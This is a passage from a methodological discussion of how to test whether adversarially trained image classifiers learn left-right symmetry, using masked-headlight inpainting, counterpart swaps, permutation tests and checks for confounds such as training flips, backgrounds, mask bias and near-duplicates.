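More sophisticated measures can have the same problem. Xu, Zhang and Shi (2023), in *Amodal Completion via Progressive Mixed Context Diffusion*, pasted objects over one another so that they knew what each hidden part looked like. On the easier images from one source, an older inpainting method with blurry fills tied with their new method on LPIPS, a feature-based measure. People chose the older method's results 7.3% of the time and the new method's 90.9%.

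A histogram of oriented gradients, or HOG, records the directions of the edges in each small cell of an image. It performed best with cells 16 pixels wide. Smaller cells mostly captured texture, and larger ones captured only the layout. A 60-pixel patch fits fewer than four 16-pixel cells across, so small parts may need enlarging first. Noise makes HOG worse at detecting matches, which could bias a comparison between robust and standard models. A standard model's fill looks like static, so it might score low on HOG even if it contained a faint match.

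**Network features.** The network that scores the fill must be independent of the one that made it. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) describes the problem in research that tries to reconstruct what people see from brain scans. When researchers built images to match features of the CLIP model, CLIP picked the right original from two options about 75% of the time, while pixel correlation was close to chance. Using another ImageNet classifier would also be risky, because images made to get a certain label from one classifier often get the same label from others.

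The choice of layer also affects the result. Deep layers may respond to every headlight in much the same way, and Woehrer found that most networks did best at an early or middle stage. Predicting how symmetric people find a picture is a different task. *A toolbox for calculating objective image properties in aesthetics research* (2024) reports that a score based on AlexNet's first layer predicts these judgements well, but Woehrer points out that deeper layers did better in the original study.

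Human judges don't share features with the network, but their ratings of symmetry depend on more than geometry. *Semantic Analysis of (Reflectional) Visual Symmetry* (2018) used 150 pictures and found that people rated naturally symmetric images, such as centred faces, as less symmetrical than deliberately arranged scenes. In *Human Symmetry Uncertainty Detected by a Self-Organizing Neural Network Map*, Dresp-Langley and Wandeto (2021) found that people took longer to call perfectly mirrored shapes symmetric when the colours varied. People also misjudge whether objects are complete. When Xu and colleagues asked three people to do this, the majority was right 83% of the time but accepted about a third of the incomplete objects.

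Asking people to match parts avoids some of these problems. Each person sees the fill alongside two flipped headlights, one from the same photograph and one from another car of the same class, and picks the one that belongs with the fill, so chance is 50%. Kamitani and Shirakawa explain why this is better than asking whether a fill looks realistic. The strength of the evidence is how often a result occurs when the claim is true divided by how often it occurs when the claim is false. In their illustration, 95% of genuine and 90% of spurious reconstructions look realistic, a ratio of only 1.06. If people instead have to find the right original among 100 similar candidates, they might succeed for 90% of genuine reconstructions and 1% of spurious ones, a ratio of 90.

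A stricter version shows people the visible headlight and two fills from the same network, one made with that headlight visible and one with it masked, so both look equally typical of the network. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images from brain scans, describes a similar control in which the wrong options came from random brain patterns.

The measure should cover only the patch. *Reasoning-Driven Amodal Completion* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows how a wider comparison can reward a system for doing nothing. Researchers often judge a completed object by its similarity to the original picture, where part of the object is still missing. A system that returned the picture unchanged got a perfect score, while one that drew a plausible whole teddy bear got the worst. In a study with 50 people, the four standard scores tended to be better for objects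 that the participants judged less complete.

Scoring the symmetry of a whole car would cause a similar problem, because the search leaves most of its pixels unchanged. Averaging over a large area also dilutes any effect. *3DFaceFill* (2021) compared face completions with and without enforced symmetry and found that they differed mostly around the eyes and eyebrows.

### Setting the chance level

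A similarity of 0.46 means little by itself. Woehrer warns that raw symmetry scores depend heavily on what an image shows, so even two photographs scored by the same method are hard to compare. Each score needs to be compared with others computed on the same patch using the same measure.

| Comparison | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The starting patch, left unfilled | Whether a flat colour already matches |
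| A fill from an untrained network | Whether the architecture and search produce the match |
| A fill from a standard model | Whether adversarial training makes a difference |
| The class-average patch | How well a typical part matches |
| Counterparts from other images of the class | Whether the fill matches its own counterpart better than others |
| An equally distant patch that isn't the counterpart | Whether light and colour shared across the image produce the match |
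| A direct mirror copy of the counterpart | The highest score the measure can give |
| The original hidden part | How well real pairs match in these photographs |

A perfect mirror copy may lie outside the search's budget. Moving the starting patch as far towards the copy as the budget allows gives a fairer ceiling.

Counterparts from other images are the most useful baseline for detecting a class template. Let $F_i$ be the fill in image $i$, $C_i$ the flipped counterpart from the same image, and $s$ the similarity score. With $n$ images, the advantage of the fill's own counterpart is

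$$d_i = s(F_i,C_i)-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}s(F_i,C_j)$$

Suppose the network paints the same headlight $F$ on every car. In the sum of $d_i$ over all images, each score $s(F,C_j)$ appears once with weight $1$ and $n-1$ times with weight $-1/(n-1)$, so the sum is zero. A pure class template, however realistic, therefore has no average advantage under any similarity measure.

### A worked example

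As an invented example, suppose a robust model's fills have an average similarity of 0.46 to their own counterparts and 0.43 to counterparts from other images. The average advantage is 0.03, and the values of $d_i$ have a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard error, which measures how much the average would vary between samples, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of images. The $t$ statistic is the average divided by its standard error.

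| Images | Standard error | $t$ | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.20/√200 = 0.014 | 2.1 | 0.002 to 0.058 |
| 40 | 0.20/√40 = 0.032 | 0.95 | −0.034 to 0.094 |

If there were no real advantage, an average this far from zero would occur by chance about 4% of the time with 200 images and about a third of the time with 40. Forty images are therefore too few to distinguish an advantage of 0.03 from no advantage, or from an advantage of 0.09. Even with 200 images, a study would reach the usual 5% threshold only slightly more than half the time if the true advantage were 0.03. Raising this to 80% would take about 350 images.

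The $t$ statistic treats the 200 values as independent, which isn't quite right because each counterpart also serves as a comparison for the other fills. A permutation test avoids this assumption:

1. Score every fill against every counterpart, which gives a table of 200 by 200 scores.
2. Average the 200 scores in which the fill and counterpart come from the same image.
3. Randomly reassign the counterparts so that each fill gets one, and average those 200 scores. Repeat this 10,000 times.
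4. Count how many of the random averages are at least as high as the real one. If there are $k$, the $p$-value is $(k+1)/10{,}001$.

The network doesn't have to fill anything in again. With only one image, the fill can be paired with a counterpart in only one way, so the test is uninformative.

### How shared lighting can produce a match

Even a convincing $p$-value doesn't show that the network used the visible headlight. Suppose that half of the 200 photographs show cars at dusk and the other half at noon, and that the network always paints a generic headlight tinted with the colour of the bodywork next to the patch. This fill has a similarity of 0.46 to any headlight photographed in the same light and 0.40 to any headlight in the other light.

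A fill and its own counterpart are always in the same light, so their average similarity is 0.46. About half of the counterparts from other images are in that light, so their average similarity to the fill is 0.43. This gives the same advantage of 0.03, even though the visible headlight had no influence on the fill. The biker whose legs Sandoval-Segura's networks filled in with matching skin could be a real example of this.

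Reassigning counterparts only among photographs taken in the same light would remove the false advantage. But the experimenter has to think of lighting first, and pairs of photographs can share many other things, such as the camera, the weather or the model of car. Comparing the fill with an equally distant patch of the same car would also help to reveal the false advantage.

### The counterpart swap

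The most direct test changes only the visible headlight. It uses two headlights, $P$ and $Q$, from other cars of the same class. The search runs once with $P$ pasted over the visible headlight, then starts again with $Q$ in its place. Both versions contain a pasted part, so the pasting itself is unlikely to explain a difference between the fills.

Let $F_P$ and $F_Q$ be the two fills, and compare each with the flipped versions of both headlights:

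$$D=\tfrac12\big[s(F_P,P)-s(F_P,Q)+s(F_Q,Q)-s(F_Q,P)\big]$$

If the visible headlight has no influence, the two fills are identical and $D$ is exactly zero. Neither the evening light nor a class template can produce a positive value, because each affects both versions equally. A positive average means the fill follows the visible headlight, and a negative average means the fill moves away from it, as in the two-pixel example with an interaction weight of −2.

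The experimenter should fix the starting colour before the swap, because the image's average colour changes slightly when a bright headlight replaces a dark one. The two headlights should also have the same overall brightness, so that $D$ mainly reflects their shape. The search should maximise the raw class score instead of minimising the cross-entropy, so that rival classes don't influence the fill.

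To continue the invented example, suppose the swap gives an average $D$ of 0.002 over 200 images, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The standard error is 0.005, and the 95% interval is about −0.008 to 0.012. This would suggest that most of the earlier advantage of 0.03 came from lighting or something else the two sides share. An average $D$ of 0.03 with the same standard error would be strong evidence that the fill depends on the visible headlight.

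A result near zero is informative only if the test can detect an influence when there is one. One way to check this is to run the test on Li and colleagues' face network, which copies from the other half of the face by design. If swapping the visible eye doesn't give a clearly positive $D$ there, the mask or the similarity measure needs changing. A result near zero could also mean that a robust classifier represents the relation between the headlights too weakly to affect the fill, so it is worth probing its internal features too.

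A positive result doesn't show how the network makes the prediction. For example, the network might use a round headlight to identify an old Volkswagen Beetle, then paint the headlight that Beetles usually have. It would still be predicting one half from the other, but by using the type of car. Giving the visible headlight a yellow lens would help test for this, because many types of car could have one. If the fill is also yellow, the type of car is a less likely explanation.

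### Masking both members and moving the axis

Masking both headlights shows what the network paints when it can't see either one. The experimenter can score how closely the painted left headlight matches the real right one, first with the right one visible and then with it masked. If the scores are about the same, seeing the right headlight made little difference. Masking a second part also makes the car harder to recognise, so the experimenter should mask an equally large patch elsewhere when the right headlight is visible.

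When both headlights are masked, matching fills prove little, because a reflection-equivariant network can produce them from a template. Li and colleagues treat this case separately for a related reason. Their system has nothing to copy, so it has to generate both parts and needs an additional training loss to make them agree.

The experimenter can also move the axis when scoring. If the fill mirrors its counterpart, similarity should be highest at the true axis and fall when the axis shifts or tilts. Very small shifts aren't useful. At a shift of 0.5%, about one pixel in a 224-pixel picture, the 13 methods in Woehrer's benchmark had skill scores of only 0.12 to 0.24. The compared areas must stay the same size, since a smaller area could change the score by itself.

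A harder version of the test places the car off-centre or tilts the whole picture, then repeats the swap. Photographers tend to put cars in the middle of the picture, so a network might have learned where headlights appear in the frame without relating them to the car's own axis. Poor fills in tilted pictures would be hard to interpret, though, because tilted cars are probably rare in the training data.

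### Making the choices before seeing the fills

In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) show that selection can easily create a convincing result. They shuffled brain-scan data to remove its information about the pictures people had seen, then fed it to a published reconstruction system. They generated five images each time and kept the one closest to the original, as the published study had done, and still got plausible reconstructions.

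The inpainting search is deterministic, but an experimenter can still choose among budgets, masks, starting colours and similarity measures. Kamitani and Shirakawa give a formula for the risk. If one analysis has a probability $\gamma$ of giving a false positive, the probability of at least one among $m$ independent analyses is

$$1-(1-\gamma)^m$$

With the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 23% for five independent analyses and 64% for twenty. Testing four similarity measures at five budgets already requires twenty analyses. The real risk would be somewhat lower, because analyses of the same images tend to agree.

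The experimenter should use a separate set of pictures to settle the images, masks, search settings, main measure and rules for excluding images, then write these down before running the test. Discarding bad fills after seeing them would favour any network that sometimes produces a good match by luck. The experimenter should also decide in advance how to score failures. When Fan and colleagues replaced one system's failures with the unaltered input, its LPIPS error fell from 0.450 to 0.153, although people judged only 16% of its results complete.

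The sample size should be the number of separate objects. Masking the left headlight and then the right one in photographs of 200 different cars gives 400 fills but only 200 objects, so the two results for each car should be averaged before calculating the standard error. Treating them as independent could make the standard error too small by a factor of up to 1.4.

If a robust model and a standard model are tested separately, a significant result for only one of them doesn't show that they differ. The test should measure the difference between them on the same images. Even with 200 images, the result applies only to those two networks. A claim about adversarial training needs several networks of each kind, with the same architecture and training data, and the analysis has to account for variation between networks as well as between images.

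## Artefacts of data and training that look like learned symmetry

The counterpart swap shows whether a fill follows the visible headlight, but the result still depends on which models and photographs are used. Training recipes, photographers' habits and the mask itself can all make a model look as though it has learned symmetry, and some of them can also hide symmetry it has learned.

### Random flips during training

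Nearly all image classifiers, robust or not, train with random flips, which mirror each picture about half the time. Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Visual Chirality*, distinguish two properties that are easy to confuse here:

$$x=\tau x \qquad\qquad D(x)=D(\tau x)$$

$D(x)$ is the probability of picture $x$ in the dataset. The left-hand equation means that a single picture is its own mirror image, and the right-hand one means that a picture and its mirror image are equally common. Random flips guarantee the right-hand equation for any set of pictures, even side views of cars, where no picture is symmetric. A headlight test concerns the left-hand equation.

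Training with random flips can still lead to symmetric fills. Suppose every shirt in the training photographs has one pocket, always on the same side. With random flips, the pocket appears on the left in half the images and on the right in the other half, but never on both sides. A classifier that adds up evidence from the two sides will count a pocket on either side as evidence for "shirt". If an experimenter masks the side without a pocket, the search may add a second pocket there, which makes the shirt symmetric but wrong. The counterpart swap detects this error because the new pocket appears whether or not the visible side has one.

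Bökman and Kahl found mirrored filter pairs in a small network, and ImageNet networks trained with flips came close to the same layout. Averaging the weights of a ResNet-50 with its mirrored copy also degraded the network less than averaging two separately trained ResNet-50s. None of this required adversarial training. For small shifts of the image, *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* found that augmentation produced only invariance, so the effect may depend on the transformation.

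Training with random flips does not guarantee invariance to mirroring. *Encoding Involutory Invariances in Neural Networks* (2021) used 165 photographs of 15 people's faces. A network trained with random flips still changed its answer for 14% to 31% of the pictures when they were mirrored. The dataset is too small to tell us much about ImageNet models, but the result is a good reason to measure invariance instead of assuming it.

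Even a perfectly invariant network may use only one side of an object. Bökman and Kahl point out that if a feature always appears in both orientations in the same image, a network needs to detect only one of them. For example, a car seen from the front has a left and a right headlight that mirror each other. A network that detected only right headlights would give the same answer for a photograph and its mirror image, because a mirrored left headlight looks like a right one. If that network were used to fill in a missing left headlight, it might produce a right one instead.

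To separate the effect of flips from that of adversarial training, an experimenter needs robust and standard models, each trained with and without flips and otherwise alike. Robust models should be compared only with standard models that have the same flip setting. A model trained without flips may still be close to invariant to them, because photographs often come in both orientations anyway. Lin and colleagues give the example of hands, which are asymmetric but appear as left and right about equally often.

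### Where objects sit in the frame

*Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025) found that the objects in ImageNet's validation photographs cluster around the centre, rarely appear in the corners, and fill about half of the picture on average. The off-centre version of the symmetry test is therefore important. In a centred photograph, the two usual places for headlights mirror each other, so a model that has learned each place separately looks as if it has learned a symmetric rule.

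Fatima and colleagues tested how much position matters by cutting out objects and pasting them at the centre or in the top right corner of 224-pixel images. The table shows the accuracy of two ResNet-50s on objects pasted onto random backgrounds.

| Training recipe | Object size (pixels) | Centre (%) | Corner (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56 × 56 | 8.7 | 7.0 |
| Ordinary | 112 × 112 | 46.6 | 46.6 |
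| With more data augmentation | 56 × 56 | 13.2 | 4.5 |
| With more data augmentation | 112 × 112 | 45.1 | 36.4 |

The second network is more accurate on ordinary photographs (80.3% against 76.1%), but position affects it much more. Fatima and colleagues tested no robust models. Their result still matters for comparing robust models with standard ones, because a difference in the training recipe could make one model more sensitive to position.

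For the off-centre test, an experimenter can crop wider photographs so that the car sits about 20 pixels to the right of its usual position, and move the mask with it. The car should stay the same size, because size had a larger effect than position in these experiments. A network that places headlights relative to the car should generate one in the middle of the patch, while a network that has learned a fixed position in the frame should place it about 20 pixels too far left. Correct placement still wouldn't prove that the network used the other headlight, since the grille and bumper also show where a headlight belongs.

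### Left-right differences in photographs

Lin and colleagues trained ResNet-50s to tell photographs from their mirror images, which people often find difficult. On Instagram pictures of people, a network reached 92% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Part of this accuracy came from traces of image processing near the edges. Accuracy was 80% with randomly cropped pictures and 74% with pictures containing no detectable text.

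The remaining cues included shirt buttons, pockets, phones and watches, which people usually wear on the left wrist. Another network reached 81% on portraits, in which about twice as many people parted their hair from left to right as the other way, and more than two thirds looked towards the left. These cues partly depend on the dataset. The portrait network scored only 60% on a different set of faces, and the Instagram networks scored 55% to 59% on general photographs from Flickr.

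These differences can make a good completion look like a failure. If a model restores a bare wrist opposite a watch, its fill matches the original photograph but not the visible wrist. Comparing the fill with the original hidden part shows that the model was right, but lettering, watches and hair are still poor choices for a symmetry test. Number plates and badges should stay outside the mask.

Repeating the test on the mirrored photograph would help explain a one-sided result like that of Sandoval-Segura's AT-50 network, which failed to restore the left headlight. Mirroring moves that headlight to the right side of the frame. If AT-50 then restored it well, the network would be better at restoring one side of the frame. If it still failed, the cause would more likely be something in the photograph.

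Cameras reconstruct colour from a grid of sensors and usually compress the result as a JPEG. Lin and colleagues found that these two steps together leave traces that reveal whether an image has been mirrored, even after random cropping. People can't see the traces, but a network may detect them. An experimenter who mirrors or pastes parts of an image should do so after decoding the file, and should process every version in the same way. Otherwise a standard model, which is more sensitive to faint patterns than a robust one, might respond to the editing.

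### Backgrounds

The best evidence suggests that adversarial training, at least with an $L_2$ budget, makes a model concentrate less on the object. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) compared 20 robust ImageNet models with standard models on five benchmarks. The robust models were ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s, with five $L_2$ and five $L_\infty$ budgets for each architecture.

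| Benchmark | What changes | Result for the robust models |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | The object appears on another background from its own class, or on a random one | The random background cost more accuracy than it cost standard models in 9 of 10 $L_2$ models and 5 of 10 $L_\infty$ models |
| Waterbirds | Land and water birds appear on matching or opposite backgrounds | The opposite background cost more accuracy in all 10 $L_2$ models and 6 of 10 $L_\infty$ models |
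| RIVAL10 | Noise covers the object or the background | Sensitivity to the object fell relative to the background under both norms |
| Salient ImageNet-1M | Noise covers the regions that define the class, or the rest | Relative sensitivity to the defining regions fell under $L_2$ but not $L_\infty$ |
| ObjectNet | Household objects appear in unusual settings and positions | Accuracy fell further than the models' lower ordinary accuracy would explain |

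The effect can be large. On ImageNet-9, random backgrounds reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained with an $L_2$ budget of 5 by 18.9% in relative terms, against 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50. Comparing relative losses makes sense because the robust network is less accurate to begin with (56.1% against 75.8% on ordinary ImageNet images). ObjectNet is weaker evidence about backgrounds because its photographs also vary viewpoint and rotation. Moayeri and colleagues found similar results in other architectures, although $L_\infty$ training seemed to reduce reliance on backgrounds in some wide ResNets.

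Their explanation uses a linear model with weights $\theta$ that predicts a number from Gaussian features. Some features determine the answer, and others, such as the background, only correlate with it. For an attack with an $L_p$ budget $\epsilon$, the expected adversarial loss is

$$L(\theta)=c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2+\big(c_1\sigma_\theta+\epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

Here $\sigma_\theta$ is the root-mean-square prediction error on unperturbed data, $c_1=\sqrt{2/\pi}$ and $c_2=1-c_1^2$. The norm $\|\theta\|_q$ measures how much damage the attack can do. It is the ordinary length of the weight vector for an $L_2$ attack and the sum of the absolute weights for an $L_\infty$ attack.

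Suppose one feature comes from a duck and another from the water, and the two always have the same value in the training data. A model can put all its weight on the duck, $(1,0)$, or split it evenly, $(0.5,0.5)$, and make the same predictions on clean data. The length of the weight vector is 1 for the duck alone and 0.71 for the even split, so an $L_2$ attack does less damage when the model also uses the water. The sum of the absolute weights is 1 in both cases, so an $L_\infty$ attack does the same damage either way and using the water doesn't help.

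That changes if the water feature varies more widely. If its values are three times as large, a weight of 1/3 gives it the same effect on the model's output, and an $L_\infty$ attack on that feature changes the output by only a third as much. Real backgrounds are less reliable than the one in this example, so a model has to give up some accuracy on clean images to resist attacks.

The same calculation applies to a pair of headlights. If the left and right headlights provide the same evidence for "car", the ordinary training loss is the same whether a model uses one or both, but the loss under an $L_2$ attack is lowest when it uses both equally. Adversarial training could therefore make a model generate equally good headlights on both sides just by adding up the evidence. Its fills would look more symmetric than a standard model's, but they would still be class templates, as in the linear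 two-pixel example.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, identify exceptions. In their linear analysis, $L_\infty$ perturbations can reduce a model's reliance on a misleading feature if its correlation with the label is moderate, or if the feature that defines the class is easier to separate. They confirmed this only on synthetic data with two features. Moayeri and colleagues' theory is also limited because it treats the object and background as completely separate features.

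Robust accuracy doesn't show whether a model relies on the object. Moayeri and colleagues added a red or green tint to CIFAR-10 pictures so that the colour partly predicted the class. The stronger this correlation was, the better the networks withstood attacks on test pictures with the same correlation.

Backgrounds can affect a completion in two main ways. The search may paint scenery into the patch, especially near the object's outline, and this scenery can match the other side of the object because the same water or grass lies behind both sides. The background can also reveal the type of object, as a round headlight can reveal a Beetle, so a model might use snow to identify a husky and then paint a typical husky's eye. Both effects are a particular concern for Santurkar and colleagues' inpainting classifier, because its adversarial training used an $L_2$ budget.

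An experimenter can test for this by keeping the object and mask fixed and replacing the background, once with one from another image of the same class and once with a random one, as in ImageNet-9. The score should cover only the hidden pixels that belong to the object. If the match disappears when the background changes, the background probably contributed to it, although a random background may also make the object harder to recognise.

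### The mask as an unusual input

Covering part of an image with a grey or black square removes information, but the square itself can also bias a model's prediction. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) covered more and more 16-pixel patches of ImageNet photographs in black. A standard ResNet-50 began to predict "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "maze", and by the time they had covered a quarter of the picture, its predictions had little to do with what remained. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 with an $L_2$ budget of 3 showed the same pattern, so robustness to small perturbations did not prevent this bias.

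A completion test usually covers one larger square and leaves most of the picture visible. The bias is probably smaller there, since Jain and colleagues found weaker effects with very large patches, but it can still affect the search. For example, a masked car might get a probability of 0.2 for "car", 0.6 for "crossword puzzle" and 0.2 for everything else. If the search minimises the cross-entropy, three quarters of the weight on rival classes falls on "crossword puzzle". The search will then strongly favour changes that remove flat squares and straight edges, perhaps by blending the patch into the paintwork. If both headlights are hidden, the search may change the two squares in the same way, making them match.

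Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure the bias by comparing how often a model predicts each class with and without masks:

$$\text{bias}(f)=D_{KL}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\text{Class}(f(x'))\;\Big\|\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\text{Class}(f(x))\Big)$$

$\text{Class}(f(x))$ has a 1 for the predicted class and a 0 for every other class, so each average is a list of class frequencies. The masked pictures are $x'$. The bias is zero if the frequencies are the same on clean and masked pictures, and about 0.19 if a model predicts two classes equally often on clean pictures but 80% and 20% of the time on masked ones.

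In a headlight test, this measure would not detect changes that cancel out, such as ten predictions switching from car to truck while ten others switch from truck to car. Counting how many individual predictions change would reveal these. The measure would also be infinite if the model predicted "crossword puzzle" for a masked picture but never for a clean one, which could easily happen in a test set made up only of cars. Using pictures from many classes would make this less likely.

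Sridhar and colleagues reduce the bias by applying a learned linear correction to a frozen network's class scores. On medical data, this often worked at least as well as retraining the network. The correction may help less with completions, because adding a constant to a class score doesn't change its pixel gradient, and mixing the scores only recombines gradients the network already has. Jain and colleagues found that training with randomly masked images greatly reduced the bias in a ResNet. Both the robust and the standard model would need this training, which could itself teach them to use the remaining parts of an object.

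Changing the starting fill may not help much. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, the average colour and random colours caused similar bias. Blurring caused less, but people could still roughly identify objects in completely blurred pictures. A blurred headlight would be a particularly bad starting fill for a symmetry test because it already resembles the other headlight. Masking an equally large, unrelated part of the car gives a better indication of the mask's own effect.

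### Near-duplicates

If a test photograph also appeared in training, a model might restore the hidden headlight from memory, and it would match the other one because the real car is symmetric. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) argues more generally that testing on near-duplicates of training images measures memorisation more than generalisation.

Training sets fairly often contain duplicates or near-duplicates of test images. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) found near-duplicates in the training set for 3.3% of CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of CIFAR-100 test images. In ImageNet, *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) counted 831 training images that exactly duplicate validation images, all with different labels. It also found many crops and photographs of the same scene. For one validation picture of two dogs, the ten most similar training images all showed the same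 dogs.

Duplicates usually have little effect on average accuracy. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) pretrained a network on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100. The network correctly classified 95.6% of the test images that also appeared in ImageNet and 87.5% of the others, but removing the duplicates lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Duplicates could affect a symmetry test more. If memorisation gave 20 of 200 photographs an advantage of 0.30 and the rest had none, the average advantage would be 0.03.

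Training rewards a classifier much less than an image generator for memorising the details of a photograph, so such memorisation may be rare, but it is easy to check for. The experimenter can use an independent network's features to find the training images closest to each test photograph and its mirror image, then inspect them by eye. Pixel distance alone can miss crops and photographs of the same car from another angle. Testing on new photographs would avoid most of the problem. Duplicates within the test set can also make a real advantage look smaller, because a second picture of the same car puts the correct headlight among the supposedly wrong ones.

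| Artefact | False result | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | Mirrored templates look like a learned relation between the two sides | Train robust and standard models with and without flips, and compare them within each setting |
| Centred objects | Two learned places in the frame look like symmetry about the object's axis | Move the object and mask together, and measure where the new part appears |
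| Left-right differences | A correct fill looks like a failure, or a flaw in the photograph looks like a flaw in the model | Compare with the original hidden part, and repeat the test on the mirrored photograph |
| Backgrounds | Shared scenery, or an object type guessed from it, produces a match | Replace the background, and score only the object's pixels |
| The mask | The model reacts to the square, so fills blend in or match each other | Measure changes in prediction, and mask an unrelated part of the same size |
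| Near-duplicates | A remembered part looks like one predicted from its counterpart | Search the training set, including mirrored copies, or take new photographs |

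## How to look for symmetry inside the network

When a fill doesn't match the visible headlight, the network's predictions and internal features can help show whether it has learned nothing about matching headlights or just represents the match too weakly. However, nobody seems to have published such measurements of mirror symmetry for an adversarially trained model. The evidence below comes from models without adversarial training, except for some results on small shifts and rotations.

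### Predictions for an image and its mirror image

The simplest test, which needs no mask or search, is to run a photograph and its mirror image through the network and compare the two predictions. The experimenter has to count changes image by image, or measure the divergence between the two lists of probabilities, because similar overall accuracy can hide a lot of disagreement. Lindqvist (2022), in *Symmetry Defense Against CNN Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the usual random flips. It correctly classified 77.26% of test photographs and 77.15% of their mirror images. If it never misclassified both versions of the same photograph, it would be right about only one version for 45.6% of the photographs.

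*Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (2019) used changes in a model's predictions under flips to detect mistakes, because predictions tended to stay stable when they were right and fluctuate when they were wrong. Robust models make more mistakes on ordinary photographs, so they could look less consistent than standard models for that reason alone. It would be fairer to compare the two only on photographs that both classify correctly.

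Lindqvist's main experiment flipped adversarial images. The attacker knew the network but not that anyone would mirror the picture before classifying it.

| Attack | Accuracy without flipping (%) | Accuracy after flipping (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.26 | 77.15 |
| PGD, $L_2$ budget 0.5 | 34.27 | 76.13 |
| PGD, $L_2$ budget 3 | 0.03 | 73.74 |
| PGD, $L_\infty$ budget 4/255 | 0.00 | 74.27 |
| PGD, $L_\infty$ budget 16/255 | 0.00 | 70.13 |
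| Square Attack, $L_\infty$ budget 0.05 | 4.9 | 47.5 |

(Square Attack changes random square regions and uses no gradients. Its row covers 1,000 images.)

An exactly invariant network would give a mirrored adversarial image the same wrong label as the original. This network is therefore far from invariant on adversarial images, although mirroring barely affects its accuracy on photographs. A short calculation shows what probably goes wrong. Let $s$ be the score that the attack raises, $g=\nabla s(x)$ its gradient on the photograph, and $g_\tau=\tau\nabla s(\tau x)$ its gradient on the mirror image, flipped back so that the pixels line up. To a first approximation, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $g\cdot\delta$ on the photograph and by $g_\tau\cdot\delta$ on the mirrored version. If $\delta$ has length $\epsilon$ and points along $g$, the two changes are

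$$\epsilon\,\|g\| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \epsilon\,\|g_\tau\|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. In an exactly invariant network the gradients are identical. If they have the same length but a cosine of only 0.1, the perturbation loses nine tenths of its effect when someone flips the picture.

The cosine would be worth measuring in robust models because the completion search follows these gradients. Two fills can mirror each other only if the gradients do, and the gradients may not mirror each other even when the predictions agree.

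The recovery may have little to do with mirroring. Lindqvist also trained a second network on pictures with inverted brightness, then gave it inverted copies of adversarial images made for the first network. Accuracy recovered to 74.54% at a perturbation budget of 4/255, almost the same as after flipping. Both results fit the simpler explanation that these perturbations are specific to one network and one way of presenting the picture.

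Lindqvist combines flipping with inversion to counter attackers who know about the defence. This method accepts a label if the model gives it to any two versions of the image, and Lindqvist reports near-normal accuracy. Many earlier defences failed once attackers adapted to them, so this accuracy claim needs more scrutiny than the results in the table, but the evidence about invariance doesn't depend on it.

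### Why results on shifts and rotations don't settle the matter

The closest measurements on robust models concern small shifts and rotations of the image. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) tested a grid of shifts of up to about 10% of the image and rotations of up to 30 degrees. An image counted as correct only if the network classified every version correctly. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results.

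| Network | Unaltered (%) | All shifts (%) | All rotations (%) | All combinations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6 | 66.2 | 24.7 | 2.8 |
| Robust ($L_\infty$) | 80.2 | 59.0 | 21.0 | 6.0 |

The robust network did slightly better on combinations, but both networks scored very low. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it did much worse than the standard network, scoring 34.1% against 89.8% for shifts. The network's robustness to pixel changes did not make it robust to movement.

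In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that the two can conflict. Their proof uses artificial data with one strong feature and $d$ weak ones. Each example has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$. The strong feature has mean $y$ and standard deviation $1/\alpha$. Each weak feature has mean $y\eta$, where $\eta=\alpha/\sqrt d$, and standard deviation 1.

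If $d=10{,}000$ and $\alpha=2$, then $\eta=0.02$. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 97.7% of the time, and so is one that adds up the weak features. An $L_\infty$ attack of size $2\eta=0.04$ hardly affects the strong feature, but it moves the centre of every weak feature from $0.02y$ to $-0.02y$, which reduces the second classifier's accuracy to 2.3%. A classifier therefore has to rely on the strong feature to resist this attack.

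The features lie on a grid, like pixels, and a shift or rotation moves the strong one to another place. With shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, there are 49 possible places. A classifier that looks in the usual place will often find a weak feature there, which on its own is little better than a coin toss. Adding up all 49 places doesn't solve the problem, because the 48 weak features contribute noise with a standard deviation of about 7. The classifier can resist shifts by ignoring the 49 places and using the remaining weak features, but then the pixel attack defeats it. With $N$ possible places, Tramèr and Boneh proved that the error rate, averaged over the two attacks, satisfies

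$$\text{average error}\;\geq\;\tfrac12-O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt N}\right)$$

so no classifier does much better than guessing against both when $N$ is large.

With reflection, the adversary can only choose between the original picture and its mirror image, so the strong feature can be in only two places. In the same example, a classifier that adds the values at those two places is right about 80% of the time under the pixel attack, whether or not the adversary also mirrors the picture. This is well below 97.7%, but far better than guessing. The theorem implies almost nothing when $N$ is 2.

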